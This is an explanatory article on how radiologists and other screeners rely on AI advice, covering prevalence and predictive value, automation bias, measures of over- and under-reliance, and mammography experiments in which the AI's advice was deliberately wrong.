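# How professionals rely on AI in high-stakes screening

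## Screening work and the ways AI enters it

Screening means checking many cases, most of them harmless, to pick out the few that need further examination. Radiologists do it when they read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) from women without symptoms. Airport officers do it when they search X-ray images of baggage for weapons, and passport officers do it when they compare a traveller's face with a photograph. Child-protection workers screen calls from teachers and neighbours to decide which families an investigator will visit, and a recruiter may screen four hundred applications for one post. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now advise professionals in all these jobs, and the outcome depends a good deal on in which cases they follow its advice.

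### What the jobs have in common

The most obvious feature that screening jobs share is a high volume of cases. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) reports that 2.15 million women in England were screened for breast cancer in 2024/25. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Conti, Capetti and colleagues write in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) that a shortage of experienced readers, the professionals who judge medical images, makes this hard to sustain in several countries. Readers therefore have little time for each case, as do baggage and passport officers, who work with a queue in front of them.

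Targets are also rare. Prevalence, the share of screened cases that are true targets, is low in breast screening. The English programme found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women, while *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) gives three or four per 1,000 for North America. Bombs in baggage are rarer still. Recruitment and child protection fit the pattern less well, because good applicants and children in danger are more common than cancers among healthy women. These fields also have no test like a biopsy to confirm afterwards which cases were true targets.

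The two possible errors do different amounts of harm. A missed cancer can lead to a death, whereas a needless recall (calling a screened woman back for further tests) means some anxious days and perhaps a biopsy. Missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless suitcase. Most screeners should therefore accept several false alarms for each target they find, but only up to a point, because every alarm takes up staff time. The balance is harder to strike in child protection, because an unfounded investigation can do a family real harm.

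Screeners get feedback late or never, and mostly on only one of the two decisions they can make. A mammogram reader who recalls a healthy woman learns of the mistake when her tests come back clear, but one who passes a woman with cancer may learn of it only years later, when the tumour has grown large enough to feel. A passport officer who lets an impostor through will probably never hear about it, and a recruiter never sees how rejected applicants would have done.

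Rarity makes the work tedious and also changes how people search. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital practice over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The fourteen radiologists there missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same hundred cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the practice were found by all six.

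The most likely explanation is that people who rarely see a target need more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a very large shift towards answering "no target" when targets were rare (1.8 standard deviations). People's ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every case whether they had been right. Since real screeners seldom get such feedback, Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may overstate the effect. The hospital result suggests that the effect still occurs in practice, but the two groups of cases in that comparison differed in setting (clinic or laboratory) as well as in how common cancer was, so it is unclear how much of the gap rarity explains.

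Many experiments on AI advice use an enriched test set, which contains far more targets or AI errors than real work does. Researchers do this because, at real prevalence, a study would need thousands of normal mammograms to include a few dozen cancers. But reading an enriched set is a somewhat different job from the one people do at work.

### Four measures and one example

Sensitivity is the share of true targets that a reader or an AI flags; security researchers call it the hit rate. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the reader or AI correctly passes. Developers often quote these two figures, but they are little help to a screener deciding how far to trust a flag. That decision requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are true targets.

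Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer, a prevalence of 0.6%. An AI with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity examines all the mammograms. It flags 54 of the 60 women with cancer (90%) and 497 of the 9,940 without it (5%).

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| AI does not flag | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

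The PPV is 54 divided by 551, or about 10%. Nine flags in ten are false, even though the AI is right about 95% of the women. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

When prevalence is very low, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so better sensitivity barely raises the PPV. An AI that caught all 60 cancers with the same specificity would have a PPV of 11%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would lift the PPV to about 35%. Prevalence matters most. On an enriched test set in which half the women have cancer, 95% of the original AI's flags would be correct, with no change to the software. A reader who learned to use the AI on that test set would greatly overestimate how often its flags are correct in actual screening.

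According to NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025), English screening units referred 68,664 women for further checks in 2023-24 and found cancer in 16,677 of them, which gives the human readers a PPV of roughly one in four. That is well above the 10% in the example, but the comparison slightly favours the human readers because a recall is the end of the reading process, while an AI flag is usually an input to it.

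A reader who works with this AI every day learns from experience to think of its flags as false alarms. When she looks at a flagged region, sees nothing alarming and clears the woman, she is nearly always right. Any ten flags in a row have about a one-in-three chance of containing no cancer. Even if she dismissed every flag without looking, she would be right nine times in ten, and the cancers she missed would not come to light for months or years.

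That lesson is wrong because a flag can be strong evidence even when most flags are false. A woman whom the AI flags has about a 10% chance of cancer, some 150 times the chance of about 0.06% for a woman it does not flag. But this difference is visible only in the whole table, and the reader sees cases one at a time. The problem is older than modern AI. In a 1997 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley wrote that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automated aids, often because nobody had considered how rare the condition was when setting the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

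### The roles AI can take

How a wrong output causes harm depends on where the AI is used in the work. In the most familiar arrangement, the AI marks the image while the professional reads it, for example by circling a suspicious patch of tissue or drawing a box around a shape in a suitcase. Radiologists call this computer-aided detection. The marks direct the professional's attention, which can help or mislead, and their effect depends heavily on whether they appear immediately or only after the professional has looked unaided.

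An AI can also serve as an independent second reader. It judges the case separately, and the human reader does not see its answer. If the two disagree, the case goes to another radiologist or to a meeting. The AI cannot influence the initial human reading in this design, but it may influence the later decision between its answer and the human reader's.

In sorting, the AI ranks the day's mammograms or applications before any person sees them, and the ranking determines which ones get more attention or get it sooner. Screeners can hardly correct a mistake at this stage, because a case that the AI wrongly ranks at the bottom gets less scrutiny or never reaches them.

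In other settings, the AI assigns a numerical risk score to a mammogram, a family or a defendant, and the professional weighs it together with everything else. A score leaves more room for judgment than a mark does, but the professional also has to work out what a given number means.

Some organisations use the score to set a default decision. For example, a child-protection agency might open an investigation whenever the score is above a certain value, unless a supervisor approves an exception. The worker may still override the AI, meaning decide against its advice, but this requires a conversation and a signature that agreeing with the AI does not.

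In some cases, full automation removes the person from screening. An airport gate can compare a face with a passport chip and open by itself, and a mammography programme could let an AI alone clear the lowest-risk scans. No one in these cases receives advice to follow or reject, so the person relying on the machine is whoever decided which cases it may handle.

One product may fill several of these roles. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial that Conti and colleagues describe, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one reader and those scoring 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas, which readers saw only after looking at each image without the marks. If "AI" is reported to have helped or hurt in such a trial, the effect could have come from any of these roles.

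### Trust and reliance

Psychologists and engineers in the field of human factors had studied these problems for decades before deep learning, in cockpits, on ships and in factories. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), still a standard source for the field's vocabulary, opens with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that the automated navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

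Parasuraman and Riley had already called the two failures "misuse", meaning relying on automation too much, and "disuse", meaning neglecting it. They added "abuse" for when managers and designers automate a task without regard to how this affects the people doing it. The more common terms today are "over-reliance", meaning following wrong advice, and "under-reliance", meaning rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

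Reliance is a behaviour, and trust is an attitude that may lead to it. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual’s goals" where the situation is uncertain and the individual vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other factors can intervene at every step. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or may distrust it but go along with it because the workload is very heavy. So a questionnaire, the usual way to measure trust, cannot by itself show what people will do with the next piece of advice.

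Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in the AI and how reliable the AI is on the cases at hand. A radiologist may know roughly how accurate the AI is overall but not that it does worse on dense breast tissue. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability. People may find such fine distinctions hard to make. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 members of the British public each rate an AI's verdicts on fifteen skin lesion cases. The participants could barely separate their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy, and their calibration did not steadily improve over the fifteen cases. They were lay people with little experience of the AI, and radiologists with years of practice may do better.

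### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over other available evidence. It produces errors of omission and commission. An omission error is missing a target because the AI did not flag it. Conti and colleagues imagine a radiologist in a busy session who misses a small spiky mass on a mammogram because the AI marks nothing and she signs it off as negative without a close look. A commission error is acting on wrong AI advice. An example would be a reader who recalls a woman because the AI marked a patch of tissue, even though three earlier mammograms on the screen show that the patch has not changed and is harmless.

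An early experiment measured how often people miss events when an automated aid fails to flag them, and how often they follow its wrong instructions. The psychologist Linda Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the 1990s. In a simulated flight task, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that flagged events and gave instructions. On six events the aid gave no alert, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions.

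The students in the experiment knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. They underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Their over-reliance therefore did not come from too much trust, at least not the kind measured by asking people how reliable a system is. The aid introduced a new kind of mistake but still improved performance overall. Students who had it handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for the others.

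It is unclear how far this applies to screening. The participants were students, the joystick took most of their attention, and events came in quick succession. They also had infallible gauges to check the aid against, so following its wrong instructions was clearly a mistake. A mammogram reader has only her own judgment to check against, which is also fallible. Deferring to an AI that is usually better than she is may be sensible, even though it will sometimes lead her to the wrong answer.

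The current official account of automation bias is close to the older one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes the bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It treats this as a risk to human autonomy because it discourages people from reasoning and checking for themselves. Its evidence for the two errors comes from aviation and monitoring tasks with non-AI automation, but it also cites studies of AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people working on a labelling task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. That is a worry for any default that needs a supervisor's signature to overturn. People with more favourable attitudes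 towards AI also corrected less, so trust does have some bearing on reliance. The report adds that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for their decisions.

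## Measuring reliance and the conditions for a better team

When an AI gives yes-or-no advice, there are four possible outcomes, because the advice can be right or wrong and the professional can follow or override it.

| | Followed | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Right decision | Wrong decision (under-reliance) |
| Advice wrong | Wrong decision (over-reliance) | Right decision |

Because the question here is yes-or-no, overriding wrong advice always gives the right answer. The simplest measure of reliance is the share of advice a person follows. It adds up the left column of the table, so it mixes good decisions with bad ones. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with ten cases and an AI that is right in seven. Someone who follows seven of the ten recommendations has an agreement rate of 70%, whichever three she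 overrides. She gets all ten cases right if she overrides the three wrong recommendations, but only four if she overrides three right ones.

Agreement rates also count cases in which the advice made no difference. Suppose a mammogram reader and an AI each flag 5% of healthy women, independently of each other. They will agree on about 90% of those women even if the reader never looks at the AI's output. It helps to measure agreement separately for cases the AI flags and cases it doesn't. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) makes this distinction for alarm systems. Frequent false alarms make people slower to act on an alert, while frequent misses make them less willing to trust the absence of one.

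### Trust ratings and behaviour

People's ratings of their trust in automation are a poor guide to how much they use it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use did.

Trust in an AI doesn't fully determine how much people rely on it, partly because they also weigh their confidence in themselves. In Patton's experiments, participants used automation more when their trust in it was high and their self-confidence was low. Two radiologists who give the AI the same trust rating may therefore treat its advice quite differently if one of them is less confident in her own judgment.

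*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which explaining the AI's advice changed people's behaviour but not their trust. The 200 participants, recruited online, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the verdict. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, people with highlights switched to the AI's answer 38.9% of the time, against 29.6% for the others, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.40 with highlights and 4.45 without. The switching rates are not a guide to ordinary use, because the researchers picked reviews so that half the AI's advice was wrong, when it was normally right 86% of the time.

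### Comparing decisions before and after advice

Better measures take into account what the person would have decided alone. In an invented example, a radiologist judges 100 mammograms, then sees the AI's yes-or-no advice on each and gives a final answer. She is right 70 times on her own, and the AI is right 80 times.

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Cases | She follows the AI | She overrides the AI |
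|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Her final answers are right in 60 + 12 + 7 = 79 cases. She does better than she did alone but slightly worse than the AI, so this is augmentation without complementarity. The common measures of her reliance are as follows.

| Measure | What it divides | Result |
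|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice, by all cases | 85/100 = 85% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer, by initial disagreements | 15/30 = 50% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final answers after a disagreement, by initial disagreements | 19/30 = 63% |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong advice followed, by all wrong advice | 13/20 = 65% |
| Under-reliance rate | Right advice overridden, by all right advice | 8/80 = 10% |
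| Relative AI reliance | Switches from a wrong answer to right advice, by all chances to do so | 12/20 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept against wrong advice, by all chances to do so | 7/10 = 70% |

Schemmer and colleagues devised two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because it is hard to tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) adopts the two measures for the same reason.

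An over-reliance rate depends heavily on its denominator. The radiologist followed 65% of the wrong advice she received, but in ten of those thirteen cases she had already made the same mistake. Wrong advice changed her answer from right to wrong in the other three, which is 30% of the ten cases where it could have done so. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, give a formula that divides those three cases by all 30 disagreements, giving 10%. Researchers call all three figures over-reliance, so rates from different studies are often not comparable.

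When the advice is a number, researchers can measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A caseworker who starts at 20, sees a risk score of 40 and settles on 25 gives the advice a weight of 0.25.

Before-and-after measures, which ask people for an answer before they see the AI's output, may change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it, and that many real jobs include no such independent judgment. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty used a multi-step design, and twenty recruited lay people or crowd workers, so these measures have rarely been tested on professionals.

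The radiologist seems to have relied on the AI both too little and too much. She would have scored higher by always following it, yet 13 of her 21 mistakes came from following wrong advice and only 8 from overriding correct advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that such contradictions arise because the usual definition of appropriate reliance doesn't separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They measure reliance only in cases where the person and the AI disagree, and compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

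Suppose the mammograms contain enough information to settle all 30 disagreements correctly. An ideal reader would switch to the AI's answer in 20 of them and get 90 cases right. The radiologist switched only 15 times, and the best possible score with 15 switches is 85. So she lost 5 cases by switching too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and another 6 by switching in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

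Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as themselves. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the gap between their score and the ideal one came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The size of that gap is uncertain because Guo and colleagues estimated the ideal score from the same data, which tends to inflate it, though a more cautious estimate led them to the same conclusions. If they are right, making participants generally more sceptical of the AI would have barely improved scores in that experiment.

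### When overrides beat the AI

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *w* the rate at which the person overrides right advice, and *c* the rate at which she overrides wrong advice. She ends up with the right answer when she follows right advice or overrides wrong advice:

Team accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The team beats the AI when this is greater than *a*. Subtracting *a* from both sides leaves (1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*, which rearranges to

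*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

In other words, over half of her overrides must be right. If the AI is 80% accurate, she must be more than 4 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. The figure rises to 9 times at 90% accuracy, 19 times at 95% and 99 times at 99%. When the AI is rarely wrong, even a low rate of mistaken overrides across all the cases it gets right can outweigh the errors she catches. Most flags in breast screening are false for the same reason.

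The radiologist with 100 mammograms overrode 35% of the AI's wrong advice and 10% of its right advice. The ratio of these two rates was 3.5, but it had to be above 4 to meet the condition for a better team.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, an AI is right in 950. One reader overrides 50% of the wrong advice (25 cases) and 2% of the right advice (19 cases). The ratio of those two rates is 25, and she ends with 956 right answers. A more suspicious colleague overrides 60% of the wrong advice (30 cases) and 4% of the right advice (38 cases). His ratio is 15, and he ends with 942 right answers. Although he corrects more of the AI's errors than she does, the hospital would do better to use the AI without him, because the AI alone gets 950 right.

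Schoeffer and colleagues show that a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong will on average never beat an AI that is better than chance. They also show that nobody can beat the AI while following less than 2*a* − 1 of its advice, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. For an AI that is 95% accurate, this minimum is 90%, because someone who overrides more than a tenth of the advice when only a twentieth is wrong must make more bad overrides than good ones.

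These limits concern only whether the team beats the AI. Complementarity also requires the team to beat the person working alone, which happens when the person switches from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. The radiologist met this condition, with 12 switches from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong.

### Where good overrides come from

Guo and colleagues note that in many studies the person and AI together do worse than the AI alone. For the pair to do better, the person needs some way to tell which advice is wrong.

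A radiologist and an AI can make a better team if they make different mistakes. They were both wrong in ten cases, so the radiologist would have got 90 cases right if she had picked the better answer every time. If she had also been wrong in all 20 cases that the AI got wrong, she could have got at most 80 right, the same as the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues add that the AI's errors must have some pattern. A radiologist can learn that the AI mistakes old surgical scars for tumours, but if its errors are random, she does best to follow whichever of the two is more accurate on average.

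The person may also have information that the AI lacks. A radiologist might have earlier mammograms that the software never received, and a child-protection worker might have spoken to the teacher who made the call. Without such an advantage, combining the person's judgment with the AI's may improve decisions very little. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed another hotel-review experiment, by Lai and Tan, they found the AI so much better than the participants that even ideal use of the participants' judgments would have added very little. Changing the interface therefore could not have produced much complementarity in that experiment.

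An AI's output can contain signs that it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. For example, one AI might be right in 90 cases out of 100, with nothing to indicate which ones. Another might be right in only 85 but mark 20 cases as uncertain, including 12 of its 15 mistakes. A reader who follows the second AI on the other 80 cases gets 77 of them right. If she judges the uncertain 20 herself and gets 15 right, she reaches a total of 92. With the first AI, the best she could do is follow it every time and get 90 right. The example assumes that the cases that are hard for the AI are easier for her, which is often doubtful.

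### Missed targets and false alarms

The override condition counts every mistake equally, but a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless recall. Applying the formula separately to targets and harmless cases fixes this. For targets, the AI's accuracy is its sensitivity. A bad override dismisses a correct flag, and a good one finds a cancer the AI missed. For harmless cases, the AI's accuracy is its specificity. A bad override recalls a healthy woman the AI had cleared, and a good one dismisses a false alarm.

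Consider again the AI that examined 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer. Suppose a reader works with it and makes these overrides:

| | Good overrides | Bad overrides | AI alone | Reader with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | Finds 1 of 6 missed | Dismisses 4 of 54 flagged | 54 found | 51 found |
| Healthy women | Clears 400 of 497 flagged | Recalls 43 of 9,443 passed | 497 recalled | 140 recalled |

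The reader easily meets the simple condition. She overrides about 80% of the wrong advice and 0.5% of the right advice, a ratio of about 160, and overall accuracy rises from 95.0% to 98.5%. But she also finds three fewer cancers than the hospital would have found by recalling every woman the AI flagged. In exchange, 357 healthy women avoid a recall, or 119 for each additional missed cancer. She therefore improves on the AI only if a missed cancer is less than 119 times as bad as a needless recall. Neither accuracy nor any of the reliance measures above can show how much worse a missed cancer is.

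### Better discrimination or a different threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell targets from harmless cases from how readily they say yes. It assumes that each case looks more or less suspicious, that targets look more suspicious on average, and that a person says yes when the suspicion passes some threshold. Discrimination, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages for targets and harmless cases, in standard deviations. If *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, and the false alarm rate is 1 − specificity, then

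*d*′ = *z*(sensitivity) − *z*(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ [*z*(sensitivity) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Suppose a reader's sensitivity rises from 80% to 88% when she starts using an AI, while her false alarm rate rises from 10% to 17%. Her *d*′ is 2.1 before and after. The AI has not helped her see cancers any better, and she could have found just as many without it by recalling more women. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies of accuracy and agreement overlook such shifts in threshold. Two interfaces may give equal accuracy even though one has changed how much evidence people demand. In that paper, designs built around hypotheses rather than recommendations left that threshold close to its level without AI.

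The same calculation shows what went wrong in the screening example. The AI alone has a *d*′ of 2.93 and a threshold of 0.18. With the reader, *d*′ rises to 3.23 and the threshold to 0.58. She adds discrimination, but she also demands more evidence before recalling anyone. At this higher discrimination and the AI's false alarm rate of 5%, she would find about 57 cancers, more than the AI's 54. She could therefore find more cancers than the AI by recalling more readily, without becoming better at reading mammograms.

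How readily a person should say yes depends on prevalence and on how harmful each kind of error is, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person with a yes-or-no aid should use two thresholds, a lower one for saying yes after an alert and a higher one without an alert. In the example, there are about 9 healthy women for every cancer among those flagged and about 1,574 among the rest. If the reader's evidence is independent of the AI's, she should demand about 170 times stronger evidence to recall an unflagged woman than a flagged one. Probably no one makes this adjustment accurately by instinct.

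*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to the advice itself, treating the person's task as telling right advice from wrong. The two readers who worked with the 95% accurate AI were almost equally good at spotting wrong advice, with a *d*′ of 2.05 for the successful one and 2.00 for her suspicious colleague. He failed mainly because he overrode the AI too readily. In the model, a person who is about as accurate as the AI does best with no leaning towards either accepting or overriding its advice. Leaning towards acceptance improves the result when the AI is more accurate, but can make it worse when the person is.

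### The dispute over calibrated trust

Much of the field describes its goal as calibrated trust, reasoning that people who know what an AI can and cannot do will follow it at the right times. Ventura and colleagues, who ran the skin lesion experiment, want trust to match what the AI can do under the conditions people meet, rather than simply be high. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a test system for trust calibration, sums up the danger as "misplaced trust causing misassigned power". It also argues that calibration needs continuous monitoring, because both the AI's trustworthiness and people's view of it change during use. For example, if a hospital replaces its scanners, its radiologists' well-founded trust in the software may no longer be justified.

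Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think that the field has applied the goal of calibrated trust far beyond the problems it suits. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm approaching. An AI correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and is hurt. Her trust was well calibrated, since the path was shorter. But she might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience, and those options are left out when the only question is whether to trust the AI.

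Benk and Sokol argue that calibration assumes a known right answer, a stable standard for judging the AI, and a fixed set of options and aims. Many real decisions lack all three, and an AI may even change what its user wants. They would rather have AI help people work out their aims and choose a strategy, with delegating to the AI as only one option.

Calibration may just need a better definition, which the framework of Guo and colleagues offers. Benk and Sokol object that this framework works only because it assumes a settled decision problem, with known payoffs and an ideal answer to compare against. That is true, but the objection is weak where the problem is settled, such as when a biopsy or a bag search gives the answer, and Benk and Sokol themselves accept that trust calibration is useful for well-defined problems. Their objection is much stronger in recruitment and child protection,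 where there is no such test and colleagues may disagree about what they are looking for.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, offer a partial solution for such cases. They argue that research on trust explains how people come to rely on a system but not whether a particular recommendation deserves that reliance. Their method puts the same choice to a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) repeatedly, then rewords it, adds details and moves it to related situations. The more of these changes a recommendation survives, the better supported it is considered. Independent human judges agreed more with better-supported recommendations for all seven models tested, significantly so for six. But a recommendation can be stable and widely agreed with and still be wrong. A hiring model with a consistent prejudice could pass every test, and human judges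 might share the prejudice.

For screening with checkable outcomes, the more serious problem with calibrated trust is that efforts to produce it work unreliably. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes one study in which seeing an AI's workflow step by step made people more critical but also overloaded them, and the team did no better. Since trust ratings are only loosely tied to behaviour, even a successful effort might change few decisions. A radiologist can know that her AI is right 95% of the time and still override it in the wrong cases.

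## Mammogram and pathology experiments with planted AI errors

Researchers need wrong advice to measure over-reliance, but a good AI rarely gives it. The AI in the earlier example missed only six cancers among 10,000 women. Some researchers therefore invent the advice and tell participants it comes from an AI. Others run a real AI on old cases and select ones it got wrong.

Researchers then compare decisions on the same cases with and without the advice, or compare decisions on cases with correct advice to decisions on cases with wrong advice. Only the first comparison isolates the harm of wrong advice. The second also includes the benefit of correct advice, so it usually gives a larger estimate of the harm.

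### Invented advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks, which helps determine follow-up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table's figures for each group's average experience come from *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), by the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

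| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct grades, right suggestion | Correct grades, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. When it was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade less than half the time. Suggestions that were too high biased the inexperienced group most, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 for the other two groups. The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own grades, which fits Patton's finding that people use automation more when their self-confidence is low.

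The 60-point gap between inexperienced radiologists' accuracy with right suggestions (79.7%) and with wrong ones (19.8%) probably overstates how much a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment has no unaided score for comparison, and the right suggestions presumably raised accuracy while the wrong ones lowered it. Each radiologist also saw right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, and the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade. A wrong grade doesn't always mean a missed cancer or a needless recall, because some neighbouring grades lead to the same next step. Still, these problems could hardly explain the whole gap, or why it was so much smaller among the most experienced radiologists.

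A smaller experiment on brain scans did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans with a false mark, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they read alone but only 23% when they saw the mark. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among the most experienced could be due to chance. But a false mark at least shows an expert where to look and what to rule out, a cue the reader doesn't get when an AI misses a target.

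### Cancers that a real AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of error with a commercial AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a device tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read them again, this time with the AI's marks. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 mammograms and marked healthy tissue in another 14. It was right about the remaining 32, 26 of which were cancer cases.

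On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six for a typical reader. Readers with long experience also made these omission errors.

The false alarms had the opposite effect to what automation bias would predict. Among the 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers cleared more of these women after seeing the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which the AI marked three areas and scored them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured readers who had already noticed something in the image.

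All the readers used the AI in the second round, which is a problem because they recalled fewer women in both groups of cases. If they had become more reluctant to recall by then, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen even if they had ignored the AI. Having half of them start with the AI would have dealt with this. The drop in sensitivity is large enough that order probably doesn't explain everything, but with ten readers and 14 missed cancers, the figure of 32 percentage points is only a rough estimate.

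Eye tracking showed that the readers' gaze changed only where the AI was wrong, which is some evidence against a general change between rounds. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of about one pause over a half-minute reading. Such a small average difference cannot show whether readers looked at the cancer and dismissed it or never looked at it.

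Fixations were also slightly shorter in one group of cases, at 0.54 seconds against 0.56, but accounts of the study differ on which group. AuntMinnie lists the shorter fixations under missed cancers. The conference abstract by Taib and colleagues lists them under false alarms, as does a passage from the full paper that Hall (2026) quotes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. That passage interprets them as "a quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. AuntMinnie therefore seems to have assigned the shorter fixations to the wrong group. The difference for missed cancers was that readers made fewer fixations.

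Taib and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. That recommendation relies on the rise in specificity, which is somewhat uncertain because of the order of the rounds. With the AI, a typical reader still recalled about six in ten of these healthy women. Cases with more marks also took longer to read, with a median of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

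### How AI can help on average and still do harm

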